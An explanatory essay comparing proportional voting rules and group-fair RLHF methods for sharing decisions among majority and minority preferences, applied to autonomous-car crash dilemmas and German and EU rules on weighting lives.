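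Maximizing Nash welfare gives the proportional split, 7 to 3. Giving the majority an eighth round would multiply each of its seven members' utilities by 8/7, which would multiply the product of all utilities by 2.55. But it would also cut each minority voter's utility to two thirds of its value, which would multiply the product by 0.30. Overall, the product would fall by about a quarter. PAV gives the same split for a similar reason.

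The guarantees that Conitzer and colleagues prove are weaker than this example suggests. As Chandak and colleagues note, they protect individuals rather than groups. The basic standard, proportionality, requires that each of n voters get at least 1/n of the utility they would get by deciding everything themselves. For ten voters and ten rounds, that is one round each. The three minority voters all want the same outcomes, so a 9 to 1 split meets the standard for all of them.

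Even this standard is sometimes impossible to meet. If two people disagree about a single decision, each has a claim to half of it, but one of them gets nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore relax the standard to proportionality up to one issue, which requires that every voter could reach their share if one decision changed in their favour. In the example, majority voting gives the minority nothing but still passes this test, because changing one round would give each minority voter the one round they are due under proportionality.

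A different relaxation, the round robin share, does rule out a 10 to 0 split. It is based on a method in which voters take turns choosing an undecided issue and settling it. A voter's share is what they would get by going last if everyone else's choices gave them nothing. In the example, the share is again one round. Leximin can always provide the round robin share if utilities are first rescaled so that each voter's share equals 1. Nash welfare always satisfies proportionality up to one issue, but in the worst case it may provide only about 1/n of the round robin share.

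Both rules are NP-hard to compute and, like PAV, require information about every decision in advance. If designers allow lotteries over outcomes, Nash welfare satisfies full proportionality. In a single round, it would give the majority's outcome a 70% chance and the minority's 30%, the same odds as random dictatorship.

### When some rounds matter more than others

So far, every win has counted the same. Suppose that rounds 4, 7 and 9 involve children, and the three minority voters value each of these rounds at 10 points and every other round at 1. The majority values all ten rounds equally. Phragmén's rule still gives the minority voters rounds 3, 6 and 10, which are 30% of the rounds but only 3 of their 37 points, or 8%. Winning rounds 4, 7 and 9 instead would have given them 81% of their points and left the majority no worse off.

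Maximizing Nash welfare would select exactly those three rounds, given the right utilities. It also doesn't require comparing one person's points with another's, because only the relative importance of rounds to the same person affects the result. If somebody doubles all their numbers, the product for every possible series doubles too, and the best series stays the same.

Leximin lacks this protection. If members of the majority claimed that each win was worth only a quarter of a point to them, they would look badly off. In the original example, where all rounds matter equally, leximin would then give them eight rounds, and everyone's reported total would be two points.

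Because Nash welfare ignores scale, someone who cares deeply about whether cars spare children has no stronger claim than someone who cares only slightly about everything. Whether that is a fault depends on whether there is any fact about which of them cares more, and on how anyone could find out.

Asking people to rate how strongly they feel won't work if a higher rating brings more influence, because they can exaggerate. In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed a way around this called storable votes, which suits committees that meet regularly. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it for a later meeting, and the option with the most votes wins. Members show how strongly they feel by casting votes they could have saved.

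In the example, suppose the seven majority voters always cast their votes immediately. The three others save theirs:

| Round | Minority's votes available | Votes it casts | Majority's votes | Votes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The minority wins all three rounds that matter most to it. The majority could also save votes and outvote the minority in round 4, but every vote it moves there leaves it with one fewer vote in another round. The minority could then win more of the other rounds, though those matter less to it.

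Storable votes reward good guesses about the other side as well as strong feelings. A voter who cares most about round 4 may do better to save votes for round 5 if round 4 looks hopeless. The minority members also have to coordinate, which three committee members can do but thousands of strangers in different countries cannot. A system that votes on people's behalf would need a strategy for when to use each person's votes and some idea of which crashes will come later.

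Round robin offers a simpler way to express priorities, since voters choose which issue to settle as well as how. If the three minority voters went first, they would settle rounds 4, 7 and 9. If they went last, the majority might already have settled those rounds. Round robin can also miss compromises. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with two people and two issues, where each issue has an extreme option worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, and a compromise worth 2/3 to both. If each person imposes their extreme option on one issue, each gets a total of 1, but compromising on both issues would give each 4/3.

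A more basic problem is that the Moral Machine recorded visitors' choices but not how strongly they felt about them. Preference models treat consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling, but someone who always spares the old might feel strongly or might just apply a weak preference consistently.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a measure of how much this matters. They put every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a parameter β, which is higher when people choose more reliably. The learner sees one comparison per user. Distortion is the average utility of the best fixed lottery over the available answers, divided by the average utility of what the learner chooses. Building on work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, they show that the best worst-case guarantee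 is

distortion = (β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

When β = 1, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time, and distortion is at most 1.08. When β = 10, the user almost never makes a mistake, and distortion can reach 5, so no method could guarantee more than about a fifth of the best possible average utility. More reliable choices make it easier to tell which answer people prefer, but harder to tell how much they prefer it.

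### Training a model for its worst-off group

Language model developers have adapted both the guaranteed minimum and the lottery. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how far the result must fall short of what a group wants. The bound grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the raters. If two equally distinctive groups make up 30% and 70% of the raters, the smaller group's minimum shortfall is therefore 7/3 times the larger group's.

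They illustrated this with film reviews. Most simulated raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short, although a short, positive review would have pleased both groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging serves minorities poorly, but limits the claim to its controlled preference data and fixed clusters of raters.

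The solution Chakraborty and colleagues proposed has three steps:

1. Divide the raters into groups. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, an expectation–maximisation algorithm infers it by alternately assigning raters to groups and refitting each group's model.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group.
3. Train the language model to maximise the lowest group's average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

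If two groups want opposite answers to the same question and their rewards use the same scale, this method gives each answer about half the time, ignoring the penalty. As with leximin, the groups' sizes don't affect the result. The choice of groups still matters because merging a small group into a large one can hide the small group's view. Splitting a group in two gives its members no extra weight.

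The method also depends on comparing rewards between groups. People's choices between answers reveal only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's scores would fit the data equally well but could change which group looks worst-off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that under this objective the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over possible answers, and this need not be the group a majority would outvote.

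Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The method served both groups about equally well only when the minority share reached about 20%. Below that, the reviews suited the minority much less than they would have if the true preferences had been available. This happens because the method uses a separate reward model for each group. A small group supplies little data, so its reward model is inaccurate, and the language model's output is then optimized for the wrong preferences.

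Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's answers and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it improved on the earlier method's win rate by up to 20%. It still needs group labels or a clustering step. If a small minority cares about something that hardly anyone else does, the shared features may leave it out.

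*APPA* (2026) notes that focusing entirely on the worst-off group also discards every other group's reward at each step and can stall learning once the worst-off group improves. *APPA* instead gives each group a weight that depends on how well training has served it so far, and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

### Learning proportional shares from pooled comparisons

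Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportional shares without requiring group labels. They define a group as everyone with the same first choice. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, standard RLHF without a penalty learns to give that answer every time. So does Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues want the model to give the majority's answer 51% of the time and the other answer 49% of the time.

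Pooled comparisons directly show the share of raters who rank each answer first when there are two answers, but they may not when there are more. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is a tie. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. A is the first choice of half the raters in the first population and of nobody in the second, so no method that uses only pooled comparisons can reproduce random dictatorship in every case.

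Kim and colleagues instead work out the largest share of first choices each answer could have. For each answer, they find the rival it does worst against and take the share of raters who still prefer the answer to that rival. Its share of first choices can't be higher than this. The model then gives answers in proportion to these limits. For example, suppose 50% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 25% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A:

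| Answer | First choice of | Upper limit | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 20% |

The limits add up to 125%, so every group gets at least 1/1.25 = 80% of its proportional share. B gets more because it is the second choice of everyone who doesn't rank it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method using pooled comparisons can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, so the guarantee can become weak when there are many answers.

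A group with a share w can still gain by lying, but it can raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most (1 + w)/2, or 65% for a group of 30%. If there are only two answers, the group gains nothing by lying.

A proportional model also sometimes gives an answer that loses to another in a majority vote. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee groups some fraction of their share and always pick an answer that beats every other answer head to head. They therefore add a parameter that moves the method gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

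They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and, with simulated raters, on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the table, the win rate is how often raters prefer the method's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer. The last column shows what fraction of its proportional share the worst-served group receives. The standard method is RLHF for films and, for the other tests, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

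| Test | Win rate, standard → proportional | Worst-served group's fraction of its share, standard → proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.78 → 0.60 | 0 → 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | 0.86 → 0.62 | 0 → 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.14 |
| Style | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.38 → 0.50 |

In the film test, the proportional method gives the worst-served group half its share instead of nothing, but its win rate is substantially lower. The result for colours is much weaker, since even with this method one group gets only a tenth of its share. The last two tests used GPT-4.1 both to supply preferences and to classify the model's answers, which Kim and colleagues say adds noise. They call the language model results initial evidence.

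A language model can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different users different answers. Brodkey and colleagues train one model to take account of users' group memberships, which can overlap. They compare each group's average utility with what the best fixed lottery for that group alone would give, and guarantee a ratio close to the best possible worst-case bound. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed lottery, compared with 78% under NLHF (average distortions of 1.08 and 1.28).

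This method needs the most information about groups, because the developer must know each user's groups during both training and use. It also works only when different people can get different outcomes, such as their own choice of coffee, so it can't decide whether a car should spare a child or an old man in a crash.

### The rules compared

The table shows the results of the main rules over ten rounds in which seven voters always want the opposite outcome from the other three, and all ten care equally about every round. The result for storable votes assumes that the majority casts its votes as it gets them.

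| Rule | Rounds the minority wins | Information needed | Resistance to manipulation | Do identical dilemmas get the same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0 | Votes in the current round | High with two outcomes | Yes |
| Averaging preference vectors | 0 | Everyone's weights | Low: the majority can cancel the minority's weights | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | Everyone's weights | High for individuals | Yes |
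| Random dictatorship, one draw | 10 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | One voter's preferences | High | Yes |
| Random dictatorship, fresh draws | 3 on average | One voter's preferences in each round | High | No, chance decides |
| Sequential Phragmén | 3 | Current votes and a shared record of loads | Limited: free-riding can pay | No, earlier rounds matter |
| Method of Equal Shares | 3 | Current votes, budgets and the number of rounds | Limited: free-riding can pay | No, earlier rounds matter |
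| PAV | 3 | Votes in every round | Limited: free-riding can pay | Not always |
| Leximin | 5 | Utilities in every round, comparable between people | Low: understating utility can pay | Not always |
| Nash welfare | 3 | Utilities in every round, on each person's own scale | Limited: free-riding can pay | Not always |
| Storable votes | Up to 3 | Votes cast and saved | Limited: exaggeration costs votes, but guessing well pays | No, saved votes matter |
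| Worst-group reward training | About 5 on average | Group labels or inferred groups, and comparable rewards | No guarantee | No, chance decides |
| Population-proportional learning | 3 on average | Pooled comparisons, without group labels | High with two outcomes, bounded with more | No, chance decides |

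## Deciding which trade-offs may be shared out between moral views

Suppose that seven voters in ten always favour the young and the rest always favour the old. A fleet of cars following Phragmén's rule would spare the young in seven of every ten crashes and the old in the other three, even if the crashes differed only in their order. This could be a fair settlement between two moral views or an arbitrary way of choosing who dies. We can't settle which from the proofs about proportionality, because their premise is that every view in the vote has a claim to its share.

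### The case for taking turns

In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk, the American law professor Lani Guinier argues that majority rule is fair only when the majority can change, an idea she takes from James Madison. People in the majority have a reason to treat the minority well if some of their allies might defect and leave them in the minority later.

Guinier had represented Black voters in Phillips County, Arkansas, where there was no such prospect. Black residents made up 53% of the population but 44% of the electorate, people voted along racial lines, and candidates needed a majority to win countywide office. No Black candidate had won one of these offices that century, so in effect the other 56% of the electorate had all of the power.

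In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier names two more assumptions behind winner-take-all elections. One is that people who lose in their own district have like-minded representatives from other districts. The other is that everyone in a district shares enough interests for one person to represent them all.

A rule built from the Moral Machine data fits the first two assumptions poorly. The recorded answers never change, so people who would spare the old can't persuade anyone. They can't count on allies in other countries either, since the average favours the young in all 130. The assumption of common interests fits better, because everybody on the road benefits from cars that avoid crashes.

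Guinier credits her solution to her four-year-old son. A magazine showed six children choosing a game. Four had their hands up for tag, and the two who wanted hide-and-seek had theirs down. He said they would play both, starting with tag. Her version for elections is cumulative voting. If a council has five open seats, each voter gets five votes and can put them all on one candidate, which lets a united minority win a seat. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier treats proportionality and taking turns as central to representation.

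However, a seat on a council doesn't guarantee the minority a share of its decisions, because the minority's representative still has to argue, bargain and sometimes lose. Guinier wanted representatives to work this way and hoped it would encourage alliances between groups. Cars that apply stored preferences don't bargain, so her complaint about permanent majorities applies to them more easily than her remedy does.

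The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues from what citizens owe one another. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, and the entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between them supply the steps:

1. People who live together disagree about justice. Each has an interest in correcting for other people's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them.
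2. Their society should therefore treat them as equals in a way that each of them can see. Christiano calls this public equality, and an equal say in decisions is part of it.
3. A minority that always loses never gets its way, so those interests suffer, and everyone can see that they do.
4. Democratic decisions have authority because they realise public equality. A persistent minority therefore undermines that authority, at least over the minority itself.

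This can happen even when nobody acts badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but by standards that the minority rejects. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality because, although everyone formally has an equal vote, members of the larger group gain power from belonging to it.

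Christiano's argument is strongest for a group that loses across political life as a whole. Someone who loses every vote about crashes may still win on taxes and schools. He also says that equal votes suit decisions in which people have roughly equal stakes, but an 80-year-old has more at stake than a teenager in a decision about whether cars should spare the young. His argument therefore gives some reason to share decisions about crashes, but a weaker reason than for sharing power over a whole society.

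### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked in *Law's Empire* (1986) why a legislature divided over abortion shouldn't ban it for women born in even years and allow it for women born in odd years. He called these "checkerboard" laws. They settle a matter of principle by treating like cases differently, so that each side gets part of what it wants.

Dworkin thought most people would reject this law, and that the usual political values couldn't explain why. The law seems fair to voters, since each side gets a share of the result. It also isn't clearly worse for justice than the alternative, because someone who thinks abortion is murder should prefer a law that prevents half of the murders to one that prevents none. Dworkin concluded that people care about a further value, integrity, which requires the state to act on one coherent set of principles.

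He accepted arbitrary lines in policy matters, such as zoning, and he accepted compromise over which principles to adopt. He objected to applying a principle to some people and not to others when there was no relevant difference between them.

The fleet that spares the young in seven crashes of ten does this. In the example with seven voters against three, the minority wins the third round. A child in the third crash would die where a child in the second lived, and the only explanation for the parents would be that the minority was due a win. Taking turns worked for the children in Guinier's example because the two who wanted hide-and-seek got to play it after a game of tag. Voters can also take turns deciding crashes, but a later turn does nothing for someone who has already been killed.

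One reply is that Dworkin explains the reaction wrongly. Westmoreland, writing in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, rejects the claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. His argument does little to help supporters of sharing, because it means that someone who doubts the value of integrity may still have good reason to object to such laws.

Christiano's argument supplies a more helpful reply, which is that a uniform rule also has a drawback, and the same people bear it every time. If always losing undermines the rule's authority over them, coherence alone can't restore it. Dworkin would probably have answered by offering minorities rights instead of a share of the decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that self-government requires treating all citizens as full members of the community, with protection against discrimination and respect for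 their moral independence. Such rights would protect a minority from many abuses, but they wouldn't give people who favour the old any influence over what cars do.

Supporters of sharing could also use a lottery, which would give every child the same 70% chance, whereas under Phragmén's rule the chance is 100% in the second crash and zero in the third. The lottery treats people alike before the draw, but the car still acts on opposite principles from one crash to the next.

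Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to every compromise. A car could give age a moderate weight, sparing one child over one elderly person, but two elderly people over one child. Neither side would get everything it wanted, but identical dilemmas would always have the same outcome.

### When separate decisions don't fit together

A voter has separable preferences if what they want in one round doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Proportional rules assume separable preferences when they only count the rounds whose outcome a voter approves.

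Suppose a car must choose between a boy crossing on red and an old man crossing on green. Later, another car must choose between a girl on red and an old woman on green. Five voters put youth first and five put lawfulness first, but all ten care most that the cars treat the two cases alike. Their satisfaction with the pair of decisions might look like this:

| Who survives | Voters who put youth first | Voters who put lawfulness first |
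|---|---|---|
| The boy and the girl | 3 | 2 |
| The old man and the old woman | 2 | 3 |
| One child and one old person | 0 | 0 |

A proportional rule would give each side one decision, which is worse for all ten voters than either consistent policy. The split could also look like a prejudice that no voter holds. If the boy and the old woman survive, anyone comparing the two children will notice that the boy lived and the girl died.

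Separate decisions can even contradict one another. Take seven voters who always favour the younger person and three who always favour the older, and apply Phragmén's rule to three crashes in this order:

1. A child against an adult. The majority wins, and the child survives.
2. An adult against an elderly person. The majority wins again, and the adult survives.
3. A child against an elderly person. It is the minority's turn, and the elderly person survives.

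The cars have now put children above adults, adults above the elderly, and the elderly above children. No ranking by age fits all three decisions. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle when there are three or more groups. Averaging avoids such cycles because a single preference vector scores every outcome on the same scale, but in a conflict this direct it would give the minority nothing.

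Designers could rule out contradictions in advance. What this costs the minority depends on how much consistency they demand. Suppose there are five age groups (children, teenagers, young adults, the middle-aged and the elderly) and one crash for each of the ten possible pairs. The minority's proportional share is three decisions:

| Requirement | Decisions the minority wins, out of 10 |
|---|---|
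| None | 3 |
| All ten decisions fit one ranking of the age groups | 3 is possible |
| The younger always come first, or the older always do | 0 or 10 |

The second requirement can be met without changing the numbers. If the middle-aged come first, followed by children, teenagers, young adults and the elderly, the older person survives in exactly three of the ten pairs. But nobody in the example thinks that middle-aged people should come first, so this ranking is free of contradictions yet expresses no principle that any of them accepts.

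The last requirement gives the car a principle that some voters do hold, but the minority loses its whole share. The same happens if every crash is between a child and an elderly person and the designers insist on treating identical dilemmas alike. The minority loses little to consistency when the contested cases vary enough for different considerations to win in different cases, but it loses much more when the same conflict keeps recurring.

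### Which views may count

Proportional rules share decisions among whatever views the voters hold. If 60% of people would rather save an executive than a homeless person, such a rule guarantees that preference a share of the decisions. It does the same for a preference held by 10%. Somebody therefore has to decide which preferences may count before the rule is applied.

Germany has ruled out trade-offs based on personal characteristics. Its 2017 ethics commission, which included lawyers and philosophers, said in Rule 9 that a car must ignore features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The rule on age overrides a strong majority preference for sparing younger people, although Bigman and Gray found more support for equal treatment when people could choose it.

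Rule 9 is less clear about numbers. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another but also states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's members couldn't agree on a consistent explanation. One argument in their report is that sacrificing innocent people treats them as mere instruments. Another is that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest of even the people it later sacrifices.

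The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system. When the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. When the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The section still had this wording after the Act's amendment of November 2023. It doesn't list the characteristics, but social status seems to be covered as clearly as age is. It also has no explicit rule on whether a car should save the larger group.

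The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) governs the approval and operation of autonomous cars in Germany. As issued, it barred manufacturers from ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of its occupants. Parliament last amended the ordinance in May 2026.

The European Union's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, similarly prohibit weighting lives by personal characteristics. As adopted in 2022, they also prohibit prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside.

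These bans apply to majorities and minorities alike. A car that ignores age can't follow either the voters who would spare the young or the 255 in 1,000 who would always spare the old. Neither group can then claim a share of the age dilemmas, and the car has to decide them on some other basis. The car also couldn't use most of a preference model like the one by Noothigattu and colleagues, since nearly all of its features count particular types of character. Under the German rule, it could use little more than the number of people, the number of animals, who is inside the car, and who is crossing legally.

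Age is the hardest of these exclusions to defend. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young can treat people equally over their whole lives. This isn't true of a rule that favours women or executives, because most people never move into or out of those groups. A child who dies also usually loses more years of life than an older person who dies. Neither argument will convince someone who thinks each life has equal worth at every moment. A legislature could reasonably permit distinctions by age while prohibiting them by sex, status and fitness, which would reopen the question of whether to share out the age trade-off between moral views.

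Letting a majority decide which views to exclude is dangerous because the majority could declare a rival view inadmissible instead of merely outvoting it. Christiano keeps his limits narrow for a related reason. He argues that public equality protects democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, and that extending it much further would make it too controversial to serve as a shared standard. He thinks courts may strike down laws that violate public equality if they do so reliably and leave other laws alone, but he isn't sure that American courts meet these conditions.

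Even a narrow standard for excluding trade-offs would justify a ban on ranking lives by sex or status, because such a ranking publicly treats some people as inferior. This is true whoever supports the ranking, so the principle that gives persistent minorities a complaint also limits what they can demand. The same argument would be much harder to make for requiring a car to ignore who was crossing legally, because people choose whether to cross legally.

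### Whether popularity should matter at all

Some critics object to any use of crowd preferences. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) respond to Delphi, a language model trained on crowdsourced judgements to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. Their argument also covers the Moral Machine, which they describe as similar to Delphi in scope and intent.

Talat and colleagues contrast morality with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, and the guesses erred on both sides of it. Moral questions have no such measurable answer, so Talat and colleagues call it a category error to average moral judgements in the same way. The average often reflects the majority or the status quo, and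 their example is the widespread hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe.

Condorcet's jury theorem could be used to defend majority rule. It shows that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a large majority is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real voters don't judge independently and can share ideological biases. The theorem would also lead to too strong a conclusion, that everyone in a minority has strong reason to abandon their view as soon as they lose. And because it implies that persistent minorities are probably wrong, it can't justify giving them a share.

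Talat and colleagues also object that a model trained on past judgements leaves no room for argument. Slavery was once widely accepted in the United States, and views changed because people contested them. They describe a moral rule derived from existing judgements as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part or object. They also cite Hubert Etienne's critique of the Moral Machine and of computational decision-making for self-driving cars, which argues in part that physical context can change moral judgements. In a 2016 experiment, people chose differently in virtual reality than in written dilemmas.

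Their alternative is to treat cars more like seat belts, which prevent injuries without any model of human ethics. This is good advice for most engineering, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem. A car that brakes in its lane whenever it can't avoid a collision still follows a rule about whom to endanger, even if nobody discussed the rule in moral terms.

The objection to averaging is convincing in one respect, since no number of clicks can show that sparing executives is right. But voting can serve purposes other than finding moral truth. Citizens vote on taxes because they disagree and need one tax law, and those who lose needn't conclude that they were mistaken. Sharing decisions between moral views is justified in the same way, whether or not the average is correct.

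The complaint about contestation is more damaging. A minority that won three decisions in ten under Phragmén would influence outcomes but have no chance to persuade anyone, because the rule would use answers people gave to a website years earlier. Publishing the rule, collecting new judgements after public debate and letting people challenge the results would partly fix this.

Public opinion also matters for a practical reason. Awad and colleagues argued that people may reject cars whose rules they find repugnant, even if those cars would prevent many other deaths. But the need for acceptance doesn't turn a prejudice into a moral claim, because building the prejudice into the rules would put the people it targets at greater risk so that everyone else would be willing to buy a car.

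### The order of decisions

The arguments fit together if designers and legislators take the decisions in this order:

1. **Exclude what rights forbid.** Remove those preferences from every voter's model before any vote, whether a majority or a minority holds them.
2. **Fix what needs uniform treatment.** This covers choices where variation would cost lives or make cars dangerously unpredictable.
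3. **Share only the rest.** Wherever possible, do it with a single rule that treats identical dilemmas alike.

The trade-off over the number of lives shows why the second step matters. Suppose five people stand in a car's path and one stands to the side. Seventy per cent of voters want the car to swerve, and 30% think it must never swerve into somebody. If the car always swerves, ten such crashes kill ten people. If the minority gets three of the ten decisions, the crashes kill 7 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 22 people. The minority's claim to a share would have to be strong enough to justify 12 more deaths. Members of the German commission disagreed about whether swerving is permissible, which is a question about rights, but either answer should apply to every crash.

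Under German law as described above, the nine trade-offs might divide as follows. The last column is a suggestion and goes beyond what the law requires.

| Trade-off | Legal position in Germany | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Human life has priority | Fix |
| Young over old | No weighting allowed | Exclude |
| Higher over lower status | Probably no weighting allowed | Exclude |
| Fit over less fit | No weighting allowed | Exclude |
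| Women over men | No weighting allowed | Exclude |
| More lives over fewer | No explicit rule | Fix where nothing else differs |
| Inaction over action | No explicit rule | Fix, so that others can predict the car |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Passengers may not come first | Share within that limit |
| Lawful over unlawful | No explicit rule | Share |

The first step removes age and status, the trade-offs on which the three clusters differ most. The clusters barely differ on the two trade-offs that can still be shared out, so the remaining disagreements are mainly between individuals.

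Lawfulness can illustrate the third step. Suppose one person is crossing on green and a larger group is crossing on red. Seventy per cent of voters would always save the group, while the other 30% would save the lawful pedestrian over a group of up to five. The two sides therefore disagree about group sizes of two to five. A car could save the lawful pedestrian when the group has two members and save the group when it has three or more. The minority would then get its way for one of the four contested group sizes, or 25%, which is close to its share of the voters.

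This compromise is based on the principle that lawfulness matters but can't outweigh two extra lives. It also treats identical dilemmas alike, which answers Dworkin's main complaint. Each time the minority wins, one more person dies than under the majority's rule, a much smaller loss than in the swerving example. The 25% figure assumes that all four kinds of case are equally common. If half of the contested crashes involved two people on red, the minority would win half of them, so designers would need realistic crash frequencies before choosing the threshold.
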